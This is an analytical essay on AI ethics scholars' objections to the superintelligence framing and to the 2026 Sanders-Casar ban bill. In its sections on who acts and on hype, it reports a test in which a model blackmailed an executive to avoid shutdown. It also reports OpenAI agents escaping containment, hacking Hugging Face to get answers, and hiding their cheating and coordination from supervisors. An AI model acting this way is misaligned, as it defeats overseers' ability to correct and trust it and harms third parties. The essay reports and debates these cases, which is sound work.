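# AI ethics scholars' objections to the superintelligence framing of AI risk

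## The critics and the calls for a ban that they answer

Superintelligence (or artificial superintelligence, ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and legislators have tried to stop or slow work that might lead to one. They asked for a six-month pause on the largest AI models, then for an open-ended prohibition, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress wrote a permanent ban into a bill. Several scholars of AI ethics, the field that studies how AI affects people and who should answer for its effects, reject these efforts, although they are at least as hostile to the AI industry as the campaigners are. They deny that superintelligence exists or is coming, and they think laws and warnings based on it do harm.

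Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system roughly as capable as people across most tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual ordering, with superintelligence one step above AGI, and describes both as theoretical. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter uses a test based on jobs, "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", that does not mention minds. The lack of an agreed definition has practical effects. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

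An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The argument that superintelligence poses one is roughly that a system better than people at planning and acting would pursue a goal that its makers failed to specify well. People would be in its way, or own things it needs, and they could not switch it off because it could out-think them. The argument does not assume that the system would hate people. The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the critics, summarised the view in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* as the claim that the machine would have other uses for the atoms in human bodies.

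### Who the critics are

Emily Bender is a linguistics professor at the University of Washington. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. Bender and Hanna wrote the book *The AI Con* and host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, on which they mock claims about AI line by line. Torres is a philosopher and historian who works mainly on human extinction. Gebru and Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that in their view drive the pursuit of AGI.

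The best-known work from this circle is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a large language model strings words together according to how words combine in its training text, without reference to meaning. They also objected that building ever larger models uses energy, that the models absorb the prejudices of the web, and that readers are tempted to mistake fluent text for thought. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team at the time. Late in 2020, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left during the dispute that followed. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. The company dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. When the first call for a pause appeared, the four had therefore already published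 a critique of large language models that did not depend on machines being intelligent.

### From a pause to a ban

That first call was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine, reported that its signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. They also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace them, in a passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They cited the Stochastic Parrots paper among other research.

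DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied to the letter on 31 March. It says that the harms of AI are happening now and come from the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the researchers agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as systems for telling synthetic media from real, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered the discussion towards the risks of "imagined" digital minds. They also described FLI as a longtermist organisation. Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of what people do now should dominate their decisions.

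Mitchell also complained, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Someone who shared all the letter's fears could also have made this objection.

On 22 October 2025, FLI published a shorter and more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Unlike a six-month pause, this prohibition would not end by itself, and no company could secure public buy-in through better engineering. The statement is still compatible with building superintelligence one day, and some signatories may hope that happens. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists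 among the signatories eight Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

In the spring of 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, took up the cause by hosting a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders compared the companies' work to a runaway train with no brakes, and asked why governments had not made a treaty as they once did for nuclear weapons. Krueger told the audience to think about agents, systems that act on their own over long periods, rather than chatbots. He thought that companies might reach superintelligence within a couple of years, or perhaps five, and would be surprised if it took twenty. Zeng disagreed with Krueger's pessimistic forecast and imagined that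 a superintelligence might turn out to be altruistic.

Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, played clips of the panel on their podcast of 4 May and answered them one by one. Bender said that she too would be surprised if superintelligence took twenty years, because "I think it's never gonna happen". She objected that Sanders spoke of it as if it were real, and that he had gone from describing a possibility that scared him to describing a train already under construction. Hanna doubted that greater intelligence is what lets one species dominate another. Bender added that plenty of viruses and bacteria can kill us. That is true, but it shows only that something can be deadly without being intelligent, and Krueger was worried about something that is intelligent.

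Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, criticized the comparison with nuclear weapons. She said that nuclear weapons exist, that governments have tested them, and that nobody thinks a bomb makes its own decisions, whereas the panel shifted responsibility from the people who build and sell AI to an invented future being. Bender also raised a legal doubt, that arms treaties bind governments while an AI treaty would have to cover private companies. This is not a serious obstacle, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its member states to prohibit private persons from doing what the states themselves may not do.

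Sanders then wrote a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he announced on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly by capabilities that match or exceed those of people. The Act would also halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. Individuals who break the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. American diplomats would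 seek agreements to keep superintelligence from being built anywhere.

The two unveiled the bill's text on 23 September. Developers would have to submit plans to a Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, Roll Call reported. The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and praised medical breakthroughs. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026), thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

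Between the two dates, on 17 September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, complained that policymakers "who should know better" were falling for Big Tech's narrative. They mentioned the "Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", but they criticized policymakers in general rather than particular clauses of a bill. They quoted their book on "doomers", who fear powerful AI, and "boosters", who long for it. On their account, both camps believe that AI development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

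That criticism partly fits the ban advocates, who do believe that a superintelligence would be autonomous and powerful. But they can hardly think its arrival is inevitable, since they are asking Congress to prohibit it. The charge about responsibility, which Maréchal and Hanna both made against the panel, also applies less to the Act, because its prison terms are for people. Bender partly recognized this in May, when she said that Krueger did sound as if he were holding the companies to account and guessed that this was how the campaigners had won Sanders over.

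### Where the line goes, and whether there is one to draw

Most published opposition to the Sanders-Casar bill accepts that superintelligence may be possible and disputes the bill's terms. Bender and Hanna reject that premise, so they take no position on where a limit should be set. They oppose the bill because a ban would lend official credibility to people who raise money on the promise of building superintelligence.

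Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of the AI industry's claims, opposed the bill on the day it was announced, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He wants an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023, and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, even one that lasts for years. But he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he calls "too broad" and expects to leave the United States behind. He also thinks the sponsors are naive about benchmarking, the testing used to establish what a system can do. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of FLI that would allow narrow tools to go ahead and let developers build more capable general systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

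Each of these changes moves the line or sets different conditions for a company to cross it. But Marcus sounds like the critics when he says that the bill covers only hypothetical future risks, not current ones.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen raises another objection to where the ban draws its line, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If so, the bill would cover some existing products, and the sponsors have a drafting problem. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

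For the critics, no redrafting would help, but they need not oppose everything in the bill. They think superintelligence will never exist, so a ban on it would constrain nobody. Their case against the ban therefore has to rest on side effects, such as drawing attention away from the discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and pollution that AI already causes, or lending credibility to the companies' own story. The pause and the approval rules, however, would bind real companies working on real systems, and somebody who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could want them for different reasons. The 2023 Stochastic Parrots statement endorsed some recommendations without accepting the story around them, and one could read the Act in the same way.

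The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a position in between. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he asserts that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. This claim covers only two companies, so it is narrower than both his title and Bender's "never".

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, is further from the critics than its language sometimes suggests. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they reject AGI as the sole focus of policy. They call AGI and superintelligence hypothetical and object that forecasters treat them as inevitable, which leaves policymakers to plan around such systems rather than consider whether to promote or prevent them.

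Loi and colleagues also object to multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations that would otherwise have lived, which produces a number large enough to outweigh any wrong done to people now, including human rights violations. The 1% comes from polling experts for their personal judgments about something unprecedented, so it lacks the authority of a frequency observed over repeated trials. They think a slower route to disaster is being neglected, in which rights violations erode democracy and governments lose the ability to coordinate against any existential threat.

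They concede that it would take empirical research to show how common this blind spot is. The objection weakens arguments that rest on tiny probabilities and enormous futures, but not Krueger's. He told the Sanders panel that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present technology. Anyone who believes that can justify concern about the risk without counting trillions of people not yet born.

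Torres is the hardest of the critics to classify, because at least at one time Torres accepted the premise that Bender rejects. In an essay that Futurism quoted, Torres considered superintelligence possible, given "exponential advances in computing", and a reason for concern. Torres wrote that success in building it would be "the most significant event in human history". Krueger used nearly the same words at the panel, and Hanna begged him to stop.

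The later dispute is about motive. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an article for Truthdig, Torres (2025) attacked a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent voices warning of extinction by AI. Torres argued that the pair object to anyone building superintelligence in the near future, but not to superintelligence as such, and that they ultimately want a posthuman species to replace humanity. This criticism of their reasons and final aim leaves open whether Torres would support a legal halt.

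## The argument that "superintelligence" names nothing a law could prohibit

Bender and Hanna have several independent reasons for denying that superintelligence exists or is coming. They argue that "artificial intelligence" and "AGI" refer to no definite technology. They deny that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could overtake people, or that overtaking people would put it in charge. They think high scores on AI tests are weak evidence of what the systems can do elsewhere. They also hold that the people who build an AI system and connect it to other things are the ones acting, whatever the system does.

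### What the words refer to

Bender (2026) argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, to cover work on programming languages, neural networks, "self-improvement" by machines and other problems. Today it covers programs that predict the shape of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender thinks the shared name makes them look like one thing that learns flexibly, although they are separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

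Hanna and Bender (2025) compare companies' definitions of AGI in *The Myth of AGI*. OpenAI's charter uses a test based on economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This threshold is precise, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A company with a monopoly might reach it with a mediocre system, and even a brilliant system would never reach it if the company gave it away.

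The scholarly version of this argument is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by sixteen researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to build. Another is "generality debt", in which developers promise a system that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for.

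Their table of definitions shows how widely the meanings vary. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an average American home and make a cup of coffee. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define AGI as the point where an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which most people would call superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

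The lack of an agreed meaning for these words does not show that a law could not define them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare AGI with privacy and fairness, whose meanings scholars also dispute, and say that being contested does not make a topic bad. Legislatures have passed privacy laws for decades without settling what privacy is. The paper is about what researchers should aim for, and its first recommendation is to be specific. A legislator who took that advice could still pursue a ban, but would name the capabilities it covers.

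Bender's point about separate systems also applies much better to protein predictors and Go programs than to large language models, the most important case here, because the same language model can translate, write code and work on mathematics. Bender distinguishes three things researchers mean by generality: a system that works on data it has not seen, an algorithm that developers can train separately for different tasks, and a learner as flexible as a person. A current language model is more general than the second and less general than the third.

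If "superintelligence" has no definite meaning, then neither does Bender's forecast that it is never going to happen. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and became a lifelong critic of AI, was more consistent. He held that intelligence means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action, and that arguments *for or against* machines surpassing us in general intelligence are therefore "ill-framed". Bender could say instead that no machine will ever meet any definition on offer. That claim is clear, but Bender would need to support it with evidence about machines rather than an argument about words.

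### Whether greater intelligence would bring domination

Bender writes that intelligence is an ill-defined concept even when applied to people, with roots in race science and in the idea that a single number can represent someone's cognitive abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that psychologists and neuroscientists have studied intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is, and that every definition involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having.

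Even if all of this is true, a machine could still surpass us. A system that did better than any person at each of a thousand tasks would score higher overall however one weighted the tasks, so ranking it would not require a common scale. The weights matter only when a system is better at some tasks and worse at others. Today's systems are like that, so "smarter than us" describes them poorly. But the objection is much weaker for a superintelligence in the ban advocates' sense, which would be better than us at nearly everything.

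Whether intelligence leads to domination is a separate question. On the Sanders panel, Tegmark told people to go to the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was in the cages. Maréchal protested on the podcast that this is not an experiment, and Hanna suggested that caging other animals is just something humans want to do. Zoos do seem to reflect a human motive as well as human intelligence. A lone genius without tools would also do badly against a tiger, and people have hands, language, institutions and large numbers as well as brains.

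Krueger's version of the argument does not depend on a wish to dominate. He pointed out that people have wiped out many species by destroying their habitat to complete some project. Hanna answered that this, too, reveals more about humans than about AI. But Krueger's argument requires only a very capable system with projects of its own, so the remaining dispute is whether an AI system would have any.

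As evidence, Tegmark cited the researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicted almost twenty years ago that a sufficiently smart AI with any goal would resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. He also cited a more recent test in which a model learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock, found emails showing that the chief executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife. Bender and Hanna were unimpressed. Bender said that Anthropic did some interactive fiction with its model Claude, which produced a sequence of tokens corresponding roughly to that story. This is a fair criticism, because a staged scenario cannot show by itself what a model would do when the stakes are real.

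### Who acts

The Act's sponsors cited a case that is harder to treat as fiction. Axios reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

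On the podcast in May, before that report, Bender described agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that somebody has hooked up to other software, so that random actions happen in the world. Hanna said the important issue is how much control people cede to such tools, and complained that Krueger left out the decision-makers in governments and companies who connect them to critical systems. Maréchal raised a related objection to the nuclear analogy, that nobody thinks a bomb makes its own decisions.

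Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who identified four things that make it hard to hold anyone responsible for what software does: many people have a hand in it, licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people can easily blame the computer. In a recent example, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. Bender objects that such decisions almost certainly require judgment, and that officials who hand them to a chatbot are shirking a duty that voters gave them.

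By the same reasoning, OpenAI is answerable for the attack on Hugging Face because it built the agents and ran the exercise. But it would be answerable whether or not it was in control at the time, and "random" is a bad description of a thousand agents that coordinate to get something and then try to cover it up. The law already separates responsibility from control in more ordinary cases, since a dog's owner can be liable for a bite they tried to prevent.

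I think this also weakens Maréchal's objection to the treaty analogy (as distinct from her objection to the panel's rhetoric). If AI agents sometimes act against their owners' instructions, which bombs do not, the analogy is imperfect in a way that gives governments more reason to want limits.

Her other point was that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, does not exist. But in 1995 states adopted a protocol prohibiting blinding lasers before any army was known to have used one in battle.

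### What test scores show, and the record in 2026

Hanna objects that AI benchmarks have very little construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Her example was SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real projects. Jack Clark of Anthropic had written that the best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with the company's Claude Mythos Preview. Bender and Hanna replied that doing well on this test does not establish that a model can program well in the real world, and that outsiders cannot inspect the training data, which may have included the answers.

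Bender's article contains a more general version of this argument. A benchmark is a finite set of questions, and inferring an ability such as "reasoning" from a good score requires a theory of how the system produces its answers. Without that theory, she argues, one cannot rule out that the system is only modelling which words tend to follow others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list more ordinary faults of benchmarks: test questions leak into training data, developers tune their systems to the test, and real conditions vary more than the test does.

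Recent evidence supports much of this. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of them met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Fable, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A gap that large suggests the index misses something important about real work.

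But some evidence of progress does not depend on benchmarks and is immune to these objections. In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named for, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

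On 4 December OpenAI followed with six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct spaces that are continuously, but not smoothly, equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

The answers to these problems could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody had them. Proving theorems is also mathematical research itself, whereas SWE-bench is a stand-in for software engineering. The main limitations are that mathematics is unusually favorable to these systems, since a computer can check the result, and that we can't infer from two famous successes how often the same systems fail.

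The proofs also pose a problem for Bender's argument that language models are a dead end because they only manipulate linguistic form. That may be all they do, but if so, manipulating form can achieve much more than she thought.

Hanna disputed a more specific factual claim. Krueger had told the panel that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code and are now trying to automate the research. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked for evidence. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, which roughly supports Krueger's claim about coding. But according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the same report said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the lab saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Hanna therefore had reason to doubt that this use of AI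 amounts to automated research.

Other evidence points to faster progress. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

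Because of this, a sceptical argument that was reasonable a year earlier is now out of date. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that no AI had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement and that progress came entirely from human-controlled resources. The claim about autonomy still fits DeepMind's figures, but the claim about the source of progress does not fit METR's.

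El Louadi also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual gains on a benchmark called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. A critic who thinks rising benchmark scores prove nothing should also give little weight to a slowdown in them.

AI models' abilities remain very uneven. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

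The evidence from 2026 is therefore relevant mainly to the argument about test scores. The critics are right that scores are a poor guide to real work, but wrong if they conclude that there has been no real progress. The systems' uneven performance also supports the critics' view that they cannot be placed at one point on a single scale. The evidence does not address whether AGI has an agreed definition or who should be responsible for what a system does. No existing system outperforms people at nearly all tasks, so the record does not refute Bender's "never", though it does make her confidence hard to justify.

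### The Act's definition as a test case

The sponsors have described what they want to ban in several ways. The summary by Sanders and Casar describes artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report on the bill, refers to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office on systems that "surpass human intelligence".

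Most writers use "AGI" for a system that merely matches people, so the summary's wording would have the Act ban AGI under the name "superintelligence", a small example of the critics' point about words.

The summary also doesn't specify which humans AI would be compared with, or on how broad a range of tasks. Models already on sale would probably qualify if the standard were an average adult's performance in a few dozen school and office subjects, but none would if it were that of the best specialist in nearly every field. Congress could fix this by choosing a comparison group and a list of tasks, but the testing would be harder to fix. Epoch's results suggest that a regulator who relied on benchmark scores would treat Astra and Fable as equals and badly misjudge one of them.

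The Act's alternative test does not compare AI with people. It covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and the summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. Either would take far less than disempowering humanity, and an effective propaganda tool might count as "undermining" the government. Because the test defines superintelligence by its effects, it avoids three of the critics' objections. It needs no theory of intelligence, no single scale, and no assumption that the machine has intentions, since a system able to carry out a coup would be covered whether it acted for itself or for a general.

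Defining superintelligence by its effect does not solve the problem of measurement. The protocol on blinding lasers also defines a weapon by its effect, permanent blindness, but doctors know what a given amount of light does to an eye. Nobody has comparable knowledge about what would disempower humanity, and nobody can run a trial to find out. A regulator would have to use substitutes, such as hacking exercises and simulated shutdowns. Bender's question about the blackmail test would then apply to them, which is whether they measure what the system would do or only what it writes when given a fictional scenario.

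The bill addresses this problem with a list of six precursor traits. According to the text Del Schlangen quotes in Reason, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen argues that the sponsors have already conceded that current systems have such traits, because they say in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. On that description, the bill would outlaw the systems that the leading labs are developing now.

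Whether a court would agree depends on how much research a system has to do before it "automates" the process, and a defence lawyer could cite DeepMind's 88%. But if Schlangen is even roughly right, the Act might bind every frontier lab on the day it took effect. That is close to the opposite of the problem Bender diagnosed, a ban on a fantasy, which would bind nobody.

A sceptic of superintelligence can also believe in the listed traits. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic did not depend on whether superintelligence is possible. If Congress deleted the words "could lead to" superintelligence and kept the list, the result would be a ban on named capabilities, which Bender could support or oppose without first deciding whether "superintelligence" means anything.

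## The arguments from hype and distraction

Even if "superintelligence" had a precise definition, the critics would object to warnings about it because of the effects they think those warnings have. The hype argument is that the warnings advertise the products they warn about. The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Both are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can support or weaken them even while we don't know what machines could become.

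### Warnings as advertising

When a company warns that its technology could kill everyone, it implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, or soon will be. This attracts investors and armies, who want powerful technology. The company adds that someone will inevitably build it, so a responsible company like itself should do so. And once people see the machine as the source of danger, they blame it rather than the company when something goes wrong.

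In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru said the part about responsible builders carries a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. OpenAI's founding offers some support for her view. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, recalls in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of extinction was part of the case for founding the company in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. It is less clear whether such fear still helps an established company raise money.

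Gebru thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to. She may be right about both, but her argument is hard to test if a share sale and its postponement support it equally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the sale in September 2026 "given everything happening with safety", which is odd if talk of danger attracts buyers. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest a more specific motive: both companies are spending investors' money very fast, and that could be the real reason they want to slow down. The companies' accounts could support or undermine this explanation.

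Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics can do this in good faith, by believing a company's boasts and repeating them. Seymour applies the term to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September saying that AI might kill everyone by 2030, and to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, who put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Seymour accepts that both men are sincere, but Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that he had called such claims "a PR game" on X. That is a different accusation, because a PR game is deliberate, while warnings can count as criti-hype merely by helping the companies.

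Talk of superintelligence can shift blame away from AI companies whatever their motives. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, begins with "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. The signatories are complaining about the companies rather than the software. Ringer says that the companies use famous open problems to show off their tools and rush out results in ways that disempower mathematicians. Announcing a proof can damage the field even if the proof is correct. For Ringer, talk of machines that may one day disempower humanity lets companies "launder responsibility" for disempowering people now. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, likewise complains that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talk like passive witnesses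 to a danger that someone else should prevent.

Ringer's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which Ringer attributes to decisions by the people who built the tools. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treats the attack as evidence that the tools are dangerous, especially since Anthropic and Meta then disclosed escapes of their own. He also says the agents did not display superhuman intelligence. The two readings are compatible and strengthen each other, because the harder a system is to control, the more reckless it was to build it without better safeguards.

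Public warnings about AI are a poor defence in court, though they may shift blame in the press. Negligence depends largely on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm, and an executive who has published essays about the danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

### Whether the motive matters

Phillips answers the hype argument with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf eventually comes. Someone who sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate the risk of burglary, but finding out whether he does requires looking at the crime figures. Likewise, an AI company's interest in sounding powerful is a good reason not to take its word for anything, but that interest is not evidence of whether its systems are dangerous.

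Phillips also points out that many people who want stronger precautions are academics, officials or whistleblowers. One of his examples is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But Bailey warned about risks to the banking system, a much smaller danger than human extinction. Phillips also says one can take AI's dangers seriously without finding extinction especially plausible. Coxon is a better example for the ban advocates, because he warned about extinction and gave up his job at an AI company to do it.

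Sanders and most of the other prominent ban advocates do not sell AI. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Maréchal explained Sanders's position by saying that he had accepted the industry's story without question. That may be true, but it accuses him of being mistaken, not of promoting a product. Showing that he is mistaken requires evidence about what AI systems can do, and the motives of Altman and Amodei do not provide it.

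### Regulatory capture, and what a ban would leave alone

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru accused AI companies of this in an October interview on Democracy Now!, which Goodman (2026) published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She said that the companies sell "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Two days earlier, Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives had joined President Trump at the White House and signed voluntary safety standards.

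Regulatory capture explains those standards well, because companies that could not avoid regulation altogether would want rules that they helped to write and could abandon without a penalty. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that advocates regulation, makes much the same point in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*. She says public fear has made it untenable for the companies to oppose everything, so each is putting itself "in the driver's seat".

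Amodei also proposed in September that the largest AI companies be free to coordinate openly on slowing down. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization" and report signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up their own standards body. The proposal is weaker evidence of capture than the White House standards are. Someone who honestly feared a race would also want coordination, because a company that slows down alone lets its rivals pass it.

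A permanent ban on superintelligence does not fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture. Companies that capture a regulator can usually keep selling their main product while newcomers struggle with the paperwork, but a ban would stop the largest companies from building what they say they are working towards. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules, accuses Big Tech of trying to block all mandatory safeguards. That fits Gebru's account of self-regulation. If so, the industry is very unlikely to be plotting to obtain a ban.

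The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposed the Act as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and give China a strategic advantage. He also said that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative", a view the critics share. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, notes this odd alliance, in which critics and people who want AI built as fast as possible can agree that hypothetical threats should not determine policy. ITIF does not speak for every AI company, but its opposition is some evidence that the industry did not want the bill.

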